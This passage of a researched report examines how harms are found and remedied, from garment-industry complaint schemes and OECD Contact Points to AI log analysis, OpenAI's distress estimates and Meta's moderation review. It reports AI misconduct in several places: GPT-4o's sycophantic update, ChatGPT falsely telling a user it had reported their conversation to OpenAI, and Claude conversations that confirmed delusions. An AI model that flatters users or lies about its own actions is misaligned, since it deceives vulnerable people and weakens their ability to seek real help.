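|---|---|---|---|
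| Bangladesh Accord | Clothing | 2,034 | 58% |
| Fair Wear Foundation | Clothing | 432 | 56% |
| Fair Labor Association | Clothing | 66 | 41% |
| Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil | Palm oil | 39 | One case |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Timber and paper | 8 | None |
| Bonsucro | Sugar | 1 | None |

Bodies that put more effort into publicity received more complaints. The Accord handed out booklets with its telephone number at meetings for all workers. Fair Wear posted its complaint handlers' telephone numbers in factories, and the handlers answered in local languages. Most of their cases came from single workers with problems such as unpaid wages or unfair dismissal. The Fair Labor Association did much less to reach individuals, and its complainants were usually unions or groups trying to form one. Bonsucro's single complaint does not show that its members behaved best, because sugar cane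 is notorious for abuse of field workers and seizures of land.

Even the Accord's total is small relative to the number of workers it covered. Across about 1,600 factories, it works out to roughly one complaint per factory every four years. More than half of those complaints fell outside the Accord's remit, which was limited to health and safety.

Where complaints come from is a poor guide to where harm occurs. Only three of the 39 complaints to the palm oil body were about labour, although the industry employs millions of people in places where abuse of workers is common. Liberia grows a tiny fraction of the world's palm oil but produced an outsized share of the cases, perhaps because local campaigners had learned to use the system. None of the Fair Labor Association complaints in this study came from China, which has no independent unions to bring them, and Anner's earlier count included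 only three from there.

Whether complainants got a remedy depended mostly on how much power the scheme and its members had over the accused company. The three clothing bodies hear complaints about factories, which need orders from the scheme's member brands. In the other three schemes, the accused company is a member and can leave. When complainants won against palm oil companies, the company most often left the scheme or sold the disputed plantation to an outsider, or the scheme suspended it. All six companies that lost before the Forest Stewardship Council had to leave it. Expulsion removes violators from the scheme, but it gives complainants no remedy and ends whatever influence the scheme had over the company.

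The clothing bodies' success rates need some discounting. They cover only complaints that reached a decision, which excludes those outside the rules and those that the parties settled privately. More than half of the Accord's complaints were out of scope, so at most about three in ten of all its complaints can have led to a decision that brought a remedy, though some settlements must have helped people too. For the Accord and Fair Wear, Harrison and Wielga had to rely on the bodies' own records, because both keep complainants' names secret to protect them from reprisals. This secrecy makes workers more willing to complain, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Names were available for the Fair Labor Association's cases, so the researchers could check 19 in which the Association had ordered a remedy. Complainants or other informed people confirmed some benefit in 11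 of these and none in the other eight.

The benefits were often partial. A Guatemalan factory closed and reportedly paid its workers less than a tenth of what it owed them. Pressure through the Association got the brands Gap and Hanesbrands to raise the total to nearly half. In the Dominican Republic, a factory rehired six workers it had fired for trying to form a union, but within a year it faced a second complaint about its hostility to the union. Harrison and Wielga concluded that they could not say in any single case whether a remedy had been effective, because the answer depended on when they asked. Still, almost all the complainants they interviewed would use the Association's system again, including some who had got nothing from it.

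Harrison and Wielga conclude that the criteria for grievance mechanisms in Principle 31 of the Guiding Principles do not appear to improve outcomes for the people harmed, and that companies sometimes use them to make mechanisms that achieve nothing look respectable. Fair Wear, Bonsucro and the palm oil body all say they have revised their mechanisms to match the criteria. The palm oil body is among the best performers against them in a database of such schemes, yet it achieved some form of remedy only once in more than ten years. Bonsucro's reformed system has funding to decide three complaints a year, for an industry that produces 72 million tonnes of sugar.

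The evidence supports that conclusion if it means that the criteria are not enough, but it cannot show that they are useless. The study covers only six mechanisms and does not compare results before and after each reform. The weak mechanisms also mostly handle disputes over land, which are harder to settle than claims for unpaid wages. Bonsucro would fail the accessibility test, but no outside body checks whether schemes that claim to meet the criteria do so. A stricter reading of Principle 31 might have embarrassed Bonsucro, but it would not have stopped a palm oil company from leaving.

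### National Contact Points

The more than 50 governments that have signed up to the OECD's guidelines for multinationals must each maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the guidelines and hears complaints about companies. Any interested party, such as a union or campaign group, can bring a case. The office decides whether the complaint deserves examination, offers mediation, and publishes a statement at the end. Some offices also state whether the company broke the guidelines. None can force a company to take part or to pay.

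The success rate of the OECD's National Contact Points depends on which cases and outcomes are counted. OECD Watch, which campaigns for stronger Contact Points, examined the 250 complaints that communities, individuals and non-governmental organisations filed from 2000 to 2015. Thirty-five of them, or 14 per cent, led to some measure of remedy, and three directly improved conditions for the victims. For the years 2011 to 2015, the OECD reported that about half of accepted cases ended in agreement between the parties. The two findings are compatible because many complaints never get past the initial assessment and an agreement may promise a new policy without compensating anyone. Later cases may have done better, since the OECD guidelines gained a human rights chapter only in 2011. But for the people harmed, the share of all complaints that end in remedy matters more than the rate of agreement.

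The system is even weaker as an early warning. Those 250 complaints amount to fewer than 17 a year from communities and campaign groups worldwide with grievances against multinationals.

The offices can, however, reach organisations that have escaped other complaints. Cambodian villagers brought one case to Bonsucro, accusing a sugar company, Mitr Phol, of violently taking land. Their representatives first filed it in 2011, and the company left Bonsucro. They filed it again in 2016, after the company had rejoined, and Bonsucro ruled that the events predated the company's membership. In 2019 they complained about Bonsucro itself to the UK's Contact Point, which found in 2022 that Bonsucro had fallen short of the guidelines when it readmitted the company. The office had no power to award land or money.

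For AI, the most useful feature of the Contact Points is that people and groups who aren't victims can file complaints. A disability charity with good statistics on a hiring tool could file a case about the tool's developer, even if no single applicant could prove they were harmed. The guidelines have expressly covered the development and sale of technology since 2023.

### Feedback buttons and incident databases

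Most chatbots have a button under each answer for rating or reporting it. Users can easily find the button, and clicking it takes almost no effort and carries little risk. It is harder for users to recognize that an answer is harmful. When a harm feels pleasant, as ChatGPT's flattery did in 2025, users approve of the answer instead of complaining, and a developer that trains on their ratings will make the harm worse.

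The buttons also serve only users. A woman whose face somebody has put into a sexual image has no answer to rate, and neither does a job applicant whom software has scored. The reports go to the company that made the product, and no outside party can press it to act. Among the mechanisms Harrison and Wielga studied, the closest equivalents are the palm oil, timber and sugar schemes, in which complainants had to rely on the goodwill of the accused. A developer is in a similar position to a clothing brand only when the complaint is about a deployer, because the developer can then threaten to withdraw the service.

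AI developers have an advantage over companies that run factory hotlines, because a user's report usually comes with the conversation attached. Suppose 20 users report that a chatbot gave them wrong advice about a welfare benefit. The 20 reports are a poor measure of how many people were affected, but the developer can search its logs for similar questions, check the answers, and find out how many thousands of people got the same wrong advice without noticing.

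Public incident databases collect harms that became known outside the company. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, gathers published reports, mostly news stories, and groups those about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically scans the world's news for AI incidents. Developers can use these collections to avoid repeating one another's mistakes, much as airlines learn from crash reports. Unless the law requires companies to report an incident, it is included only if somebody notices it, tells a journalist or posts about it, and persuades an editor that readers would care. Each step further reduces the share of harms recorded and favours dramatic cases. The databases also count events, so they are poorly suited to recording gradual harms, such as a hiring tool slightly disfavouring one group for three years.

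One diffuse harm reached the AI Incident Database without a complaint from the people affected. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers had found the fault, and people familiar with the project described it to the reporter. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If they had, the women affected would have known only that they had been rejected, and would have had no other grounds for complaint.

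### Why one applicant cannot see a bias

The hiring tool discussed earlier passes 30 per cent of one group and 27 per cent of the other. Of every 100 applicants from the disfavoured group, it rejects 73, only three of whom would have passed at the other group's rate. A rejected applicant from the disfavoured group who blames bias will therefore be right about 4 per cent of the time.

More rejections help her very little. Each one is only 1.04 times as likely if the tool is biased as if it is fair (0.73 divided by 0.70). If she starts out thinking the two equally likely and the same tool then rejects her ten times in a row, she should put the chance of bias at about 60 per cent. To reach 95 per cent she would need about 70 rejections in a row. Even this assumes that she knows the pass rate of the other group, which no applicant does. With slight statistical discrimination, the share of victims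 who recognise the harm is therefore close to zero, however alert they are, and it stays close to zero when multiplied by the other shares.

Janis Wong, a policy adviser at the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told British parliamentarians in December 2025 that automated decisions may each be broadly free of bias but together form patterns that nobody can spot (transcript, Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

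*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The systems are also opaque, so it is unclear why they produced a given result. The report finds that many regulators deal with some AI harms but none coordinates the others' work, which leaves gaps where people have no redress. The Committee also thinks developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

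An applicant who tried to trace the cause of a rejection would run into this division of responsibility. The employer may have bought its screening software from a vendor that built it on another company's language model. In that case, the employer could see her score but not how the software produced it. The vendor would know its own software but not what the model learned in training, and the model's developer would never have heard of her. Each could sincerely tell her that the fault probably lay elsewhere, and she would have to win an argument with all three before anyone owed her a remedy.

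Several proposals from the Joint Committee on Human Rights would increase the share of harmed people who get through particular steps toward making a complaint. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that anyone deploying a system with significant effects on people would have to disclose its use and explain what it is for. The Committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) also calls for a single independent regulator as the central point of contact for concerns about AI, which would make it easier to find where to complain.

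These measures would help a worker whom software had flagged for disciplinary action without good reason, a harm the Committee heard about. She knows that something has happened to her, but needs to learn that software was involved and where to object. The measures would help the applicant facing a three-point gap much less, because she would still have no other scores to compare with her own. Louise Hooper, a barrister who gave evidence beside Wong, went further, saying that companies can keep their commercial secrets but should disclose what they feed into their systems and show that they test the outputs for human rights breaches. Published pass rates for each group would let a charity or a journalist spot the gap and complain on behalf of everyone affected. The Committee also wants its regulator to monitor AI harms itself, without waiting for complaints.

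None of this is law. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline for a reply passed without any commitments. In the EU, the AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act, even if they suffered no harm. This right again suits organisations better than individuals.

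Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. Mobley sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. In May 2025 a US federal judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

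Mobley's suspicion was reasonable, but a run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination. If employers invite only two applicants in every hundred to interview, about one applicant in eight would receive 100 rejections in a row even without bias. As with a union's complaint to the Fair Labor Association, one person's claim came to stand for many. Unlike union members, these applicants could not compare their results with one another, and Workday told the court that employers had used its tools to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Finding out whether older applicants did worse requires records that Workday and its customers hold, and no number of complaints would have produced them.

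## Measuring harm directly in a deployed AI system

A developer that hosts its model on its own servers can log every use, draw a sample from any hour of the year and read what the system did. It can therefore look for harm without waiting for anyone to complain. Clothing brands have rarely been able to do this. An auditor who spends three days a year in a factory sees about one working day in a hundred, and managers often know the dates in advance.

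The developer can also change the system for everyone at once. Fire safety work under the Bangladesh Accord took years because each building needed its own repairs, whereas a developer can replace a model over a weekend. But a bad update can also reach every user within a day or two, while a locked exit endangers the workers in one factory.

Even a developer that logs everything cannot see four things.

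1. Effects outside the conversation. If someone stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice, the log will not show it unless the user comes back and says so.
2. People who are not users. A user's former partner may appear in hundreds of messages, always as the user describes her, and she has no chance to correct them.
3. Deployers' decisions. A developer may log an employer's request to summarise a CV, but not whether the employer then interviewed the applicant.
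4. Copies of open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Anyone can run a copy on their own computers, where the developer can neither log its use nor withdraw a faulty version.

A developer could partly close the gap in what it knows about deployers. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) notes that developers have leverage, including through contracts, over the companies that build on their models. A contract could require an employer to report the pass rates of different groups of applicants.

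### Estimating prevalence

A count of complaints depends on how many victims recognise the harm, know where to report it and dare to do so. A company can avoid relying on victims' reports by looking for the harm itself and estimating its prevalence.

1. Define the harm narrowly enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether it is there.
2. Draw a random sample of people or of conversations. A sample of conversations gives more weight to people who use the system a lot.
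3. Classify each case. People can read a few thousand conversations, and a language model can sort a million.
4. Check a share of the classifier's decisions by hand, including conversations it passed as harmless.
5. Compare groups and languages, drawing extra cases from the small ones.
6. Repeat the measurement with the same definition and method.

Suppose a service has a million users. Reviewers examine 5,000 of them, chosen at random, and find that the system has harmed 100, or 2 per cent. The standard error, which measures how far chance would typically move that figure, is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 5,000, or about 0.2 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 1.6 to 2.4 per cent, so the system has probably harmed between 16,000 and 24,000 people. In the earlier example of the same harm, 20 complaints were compatible with anything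 from 2,500 to 160,000 people harmed. The size of the service hardly affects the precision of the estimate, and a sample of 5,000 would give the same percentage interval for 100 million users.

Measuring harm to a particular group, or a change over time, requires a larger sample. If 500 of the 5,000 people speak a particular language and the system has harmed ten of them, the rate is again 2 per cent, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. If the rate in the next quarter's full sample of 5,000 is 1.5 per cent, the apparent improvement could still be due to chance.

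### How classifier errors swamp a rare harm

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that every judgement was correct, but no classifier judges a million conversations without mistakes. A classifier might, for example, catch 90 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones.

| In a million conversations | Harm in 2% | Harm in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
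| Harmful conversations | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 18,000 | 900 |
| Harmless but flagged | 9,800 | 9,990 |
| Share the classifier flags | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 8% |

The classifier overstates the common harm by about 40 per cent and makes the rare one look eleven times as common as it is. The company can correct for this if it knows the error rates:

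True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the rare harm, the formula gives the right answer, 0.1 per cent, if the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. If that rate is really 0.9 per cent, the same number of flags means there is twice as much harm, and if it is 1.1 per cent, the formula gives a negative number. Reviewers would have to read about 38,000 harmless conversations to estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

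Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If reviewers read 500 of the 10,890 and find 41 real cases, the flagged conversations probably include between 600 and 1,200 real cases. That is a minimum for the total, because the classifier missed another 100. Those are hard to find, since only about one in 10,000 of the conversations it passed is a real case. For a rare harm, a minimum that people have checked is more useful than a raw percentage. Reviewers also have to check each language separately. If the classifier raised false alarms twice as often in Tamil as in English, Tamil speakers would appear to suffer almost twice as much harm even if the true rates were equal.

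### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), is the best-documented system for studying logs. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. A model then gives each group a title. The software discards groups with too few accounts, and another model removes any group whose description contains private information. Analysts browse the remaining groups without reading the conversations.

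Clio was designed to find harms that nobody has defined yet, which a prevalence estimate cannot do. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the accounts were producing spam, so Anthropic banned them. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, far less than a single factory audit.

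Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's work at several stages. Reviewers judged 96 per cent of 200 summaries accurate. On 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, Clio correctly identified the topic 94 per cent of the time, and at least 92 per cent in every language. Its accuracy was lower, at 84 per cent, on invented conversations about harmful subjects, which matter most for monitoring.

Clio also misses some kinds of harm. It looks for patterns across many conversations, so it will not find a single extreme case. It mainly clusters conversations by what the user asked for, so if Claude gave slightly worse advice to one group of people on every subject, those conversations would be scattered across thousands of clusters. The published analysis also left out business customers, including those who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, which would exclude most hiring tools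 built on Claude.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to measure a harm they had defined in advance. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They graded this "disempowerment potential" from none to severe. In a severe case, for example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones and a larger model graded the rest.

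Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Raman and colleagues point out that an unlikely harm in a very common task can still be a substantial risk. Potential for harm also varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

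Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's grades with human ones, and more than 95 per cent were within one level. On a four-level scale that is a lenient test, because a conversation that the model grades "severe" and a person grades "moderate" counts as agreement, and the severe rate depends on the line between those two levels. The intervals are very narrow because the sample is huge, but they do not account for grading errors. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the results as precise estimates.

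To find actual harm, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation that a user had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of regretted actions in 0.018 per cent. They think these figures are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. However, false alarms could inflate the figures.

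### OpenAI's estimates of mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
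| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's rate of psychosis or mania is seven times lower when it counts messages instead of people, so readers need to know which it counted. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) estimated its total of 1.2 million people by applying OpenAI's rate of 0.15 per cent of users to 800 million weekly users.

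The estimate of 1.2 million could be far from the true number. OpenAI acknowledged that its method could raise false alarms, comparing it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it gave no sample size, confidence interval or error rate for its percentages. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. OpenAI said the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

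The figures also count people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Knowing whether it harmed them requires knowing how it replied. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in live use by 65 per cent for severe mental health symptoms and for suicide, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates themselves, so a 65 per cent cut could mean a fall from 40 per cent to 14 or from 4 per cent to 1.4.

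OpenAI published scores on a set of difficult test conversations, in which the new model gave a satisfactory reply about suicide 91 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad replies, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. ABC7 News was therefore wrong to conclude that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. A satisfactory reply was also hard to define, and the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

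### What outsiders can check

Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so another developer could run the same study on its own logs. But nobody outside Anthropic can draw a new sample of Claude conversations, and OpenAI's announcement included even less that outsiders could use.

Outsiders can test a chatbot from their own accounts. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, did this with ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). These tests show that a failure can happen, but not how many teenagers experience it. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists questions that only OpenAI could answer, using its own records, such as how often the system fails to alert parents when it should and how long an alert takes to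 reach them.

Users can also share their own logs. Fortune (2025) describes how Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the full chats of a man named Brooks, who spiralled into paranoia over about three weeks of talking to ChatGPT. Adler found that the chatbot had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had reported their conversation to OpenAI. A user who believes this has less reason to complain through a real channel. A single log shows how a harm develops in far more detail than a percentage can, but users who volunteer their logs are not a random sample. To check prevalence, an independent reviewer would have to sample conversations from the developer's system and reclassify them, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' readings.

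### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and measuring harm from logs requires a person or software to read those conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a woman who felt "like she read people's diaries for a living" and a tiny team that could not keep up with millions of messages. If users think the company is reading their chats, some will hold back or leave, and they may be the ones with the most to hide or fear.

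Anthropic's main reply is that software can do nearly all the reading. When Tamkin and colleagues audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the groups that analysts would see. Clio does not support analysis by location, and Anthropic consulted civil society organisations while developing it. But Tamkin and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee privacy mathematically, because Clio produces free text, and that a summary might reveal something sensitive about a whole community without naming anyone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from such summaries.

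The protections are also weaker when Anthropic uses Clio to catch people who break its rules. For this purpose, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, links results to accounts, and lets a few authorised employees read flagged conversations. That may be necessary, since Anthropic cannot ban an account it cannot identify. Estimating how common a harm is does not require identifying anyone, so the privacy objection to it is weaker.

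A mistaken flag also does less damage in a prevalence estimate, where it slightly distorts a percentage, than in enforcement, where an innocent person can lose their account. Clio showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged people who only wanted help with a CV. BSR's guide advises companies to look for new risks created by their protective measures, and false accusations are one such risk.

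Even when the only aim is to measure harm, some conflict with privacy remains. Reviewers have to read some raw conversations to check the classifier, and if they read only those of people who consent, the sample is no longer random. Deleting logs quickly protects users but makes it impossible to measure an earlier month again. To study trends, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps for longer. Disempowerment potential rose in these conversations during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or the users who sent ratings had. A sensible compromise might be to keep a small random sample, stripped of account details, under the control of someone other than the product team.

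### Asking people away from the accused

Logs do not record what happens after the conversation, so finding out requires asking people. In the garment industry, the answers have depended heavily on the setting in which workers were asked. Workers in Bangladesh reported far more harassment in one auditing firm's survey than its factory audits recorded.

Moving the interview out of the factory helps, but workers may still fear that their answers will get back to a manager. Boudreau, who ran the trial of safety committees, and three other economists compared ways of questioning a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer's workers by telephone. When interviewers asked directly, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 per cent sexual harassment and 9.9 per cent threatening behaviour. For other workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever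 the worker had said. This raised estimated reports of physical harassment by 290 per cent, of sexual harassment by 271 per cent and of threats by 45 per cent. Neither spending time building rapport nor leaving the worker's team off the record made a significant difference.

The method works because a recorded "yes" does not prove that the worker reported harassment. Suppose the survey software changes one "no" in five to "yes", and managers have harassed 5 per cent of workers, all of whom report it. The records will show 24 per cent answering "yes", and the software will have produced about four in five of those answers. To recover the true rate, the researcher subtracts 20 from 24 and divides the result by 0.8, which gives 5 per cent. This is the same correction used for a classifier's false alarms, except that the researcher knows the false-alarm rate exactly because she set it. Protecting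 workers this way requires a larger sample.

When an AI developer asks about harm inside its own chat window, users who depend on the chatbot and are afraid of losing it may hold back, as workers may when a manager sits in on their interview. An independent survey avoids this problem and can cover every chatbot people use, including those whose developers publish nothing, as well as relatives and others who use none. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. The study shows how many people could be exposed to bad advice, but not how many received it.

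The comparison with garment workers fails when people do not know that anything is wrong. Most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues identified as having adopted false beliefs went on believing them, so a promise of confidentiality would not get those users to report a harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophancy in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was also hard to detect because the people it flattered mostly liked it. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

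Training on users' ratings was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on users with bad intentions. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and habits with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version.

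Only some of the expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, had doubts about the update. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured either. It had to weigh good test results against a few testers' doubts, and it released the update.

OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against release, but that the new version had won the A/B test because users came back more often. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. In both, OpenAI lacked a measure of the harm and released the model because of favourable user data. In The Decoder's account, it also overruled people who had correctly identified the harm.

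OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No clothing brand could correct a fault across all its suppliers that fast. But OpenAI caught the problem by monitoring a model already in public use, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

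Sharma and colleagues later found the same weakness in ratings of Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have acted, or made moral judgements, against their own values, often with signs of regret. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

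OpenAI already had the evidence it needed to look for more serious harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that its investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. It also reports that a study published that March had produced troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the idea was set aside for months. OpenAI published figures on distress in October, but it compared live use only with the August version of GPT-5, so the figures don't show how many people the April update had harmed.

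## Follow-through: what happens after a harm is found

Follow-through is the work a company does after someone finds a harm, which includes fixing the cause, checking that the fix worked, and providing remedy. OpenAI was able to end its model's sycophancy in April 2025 by restoring an older version, but few harms are that easy to undo. An employer might learn, for example, that its hiring tool passes 30 per cent of one group of applicants and 27 per cent of another, equally qualified group.

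1. Assign an owner. One manager gets the responsibility, a budget and a deadline. Otherwise the employer may wait for the vendor to change the software while the vendor waits for a customer to insist.
2. Fix the cause. If the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, the vendor changes how it scores them. Passing more applicants from both groups would leave the difference between them.
3. Check the result with evidence other than the fixer's word. Somebody outside the vendor's team recalculates the pass rates on new applicants. Detecting a three-point gap takes about 3,500 from each group, so a small employer would have to pool its records with others.
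4. Inform the people affected. That means everyone in the group whom the tool rejected, because nobody knows which of them it rejected unfairly.
5. Provide remedy.

Remedy, the last step, is difficult when the harm is spread across many people. Of a million applicants in the disfavoured group, the hiring tool rejects 730,000, including 30,000 who lose an interview because of bias. The vendor can run the corrected tool on the saved applications and see who now passes. This comes closer to identifying the victims than an inspector could in a factory that kept no time sheets. If the jobs are no longer open, the employer can offer money instead. At 500 dollars for each lost interview, it would owe 15 million dollars, or about 20 dollars each if split among everyone rejected. Hardly anyone would sue for 20 dollars, so an employer risks little by skipping this step.

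Supply-chain auditors usually check the second step and sometimes the third. Anner compared correction rates for fire safety and union rights and found that results vary by subject. Companies seldom publish enough for an outsider to follow one set of findings to the end, but Meta did from 2022 to 2025.

### BSR's review of May 2021

In spring 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, escalated. Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, Hamas fired rockets into Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza until a ceasefire on 20 May. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech and a rise in antisemitic posts. That September, Meta's Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether the company's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content was biased. Meta hired BSR, the non-profit that had assessed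 Facebook in Myanmar, for what it called rapid due diligence, which is quicker than a full impact assessment.

This time BSR could examine internal enforcement data and individual removals as well as interview people. It found both over-enforcement, where Meta wrongly deleted posts and penalised accounts, and under-enforcement, where Meta left up posts that broke the rules. Arabic speakers suffered more wrongful deletions per user, while Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up. But BSR also found that Meta had missed some praise of Hamas and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

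Much of the difference came from ordinary gaps in staffing and software. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis, and on peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold. It may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. The Arabic classifier was trained on reviewers' past decisions, so it probably repeated their mistakes.

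Meta's rules were another cause. They banned praise of "dangerous" organisations and relied on American terrorist lists, which focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. Because Hamas governed Gaza, a Palestinian could break the rules by praising something the local government had done, while an Israeli praising their own government would not. These violations also carried some of the heaviest penalties.

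One easily noticed mistake removed #AlAqsa, a hashtag people were using for the mosque, from search results. An employee of a contractor had added it to a list of blocked terms while updating the list with terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Users reported the problem on 11 May, and Meta published the reason the next day.

The penalties that followed wrongful deletions were much harder to see. Each deletion could add a "strike" to the user's account. Strikes could make the account harder to find, which Meta told users about, or push its posts lower in other people's feeds, which it did not. A journalist whose posts were pushed lower would have noticed, at most, that fewer people were reading them. Meta cancelled a strike only after a successful appeal, so in September 2022 people who had never appealed still had false strikes from the crisis.

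BSR found no sign that Meta or its staff intended to harm any group, and called the bias unintentional. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, welcomed the report as proof that Meta's censorship of Palestinian content was "fundamentally biased". Intent makes little difference to someone whose post was removed, but it affects the remedy, because better classifiers and more reviewers would not help against deliberate discrimination. Nobody had data on how often Arabic or Hebrew posts in the region broke the rules, so BSR could not determine the right rate of removal or the size of the bias.

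As in Myanmar, BSR held Meta responsible for its wrongful deletions. It concluded that Meta's own actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and assembly, political participation and freedom from discrimination. The Guiding Principles call for remedy of such harm.

### Twenty-one recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022). Four were about the content rules, four about transparency, ten about daily operations, and three about issues beyond Meta alone, such as how counterterrorism law applies to social media. In its first response, Meta (2022) accepted ten, accepted four in part, and promised to study whether six others were feasible. It declined one, a request to fund public research on counterterrorism law, because it does not pay for legal guidance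 for other companies.

Meta then published three updates, each covering the year to the end of June. In its final update, Meta moved four recommendations between categories, and the last column of this table counts those four as complete in every year.

| Position at | Complete | In progress | No further action or updates | Complete, counted the same way each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
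| June 2024 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| June 2025 | 16 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

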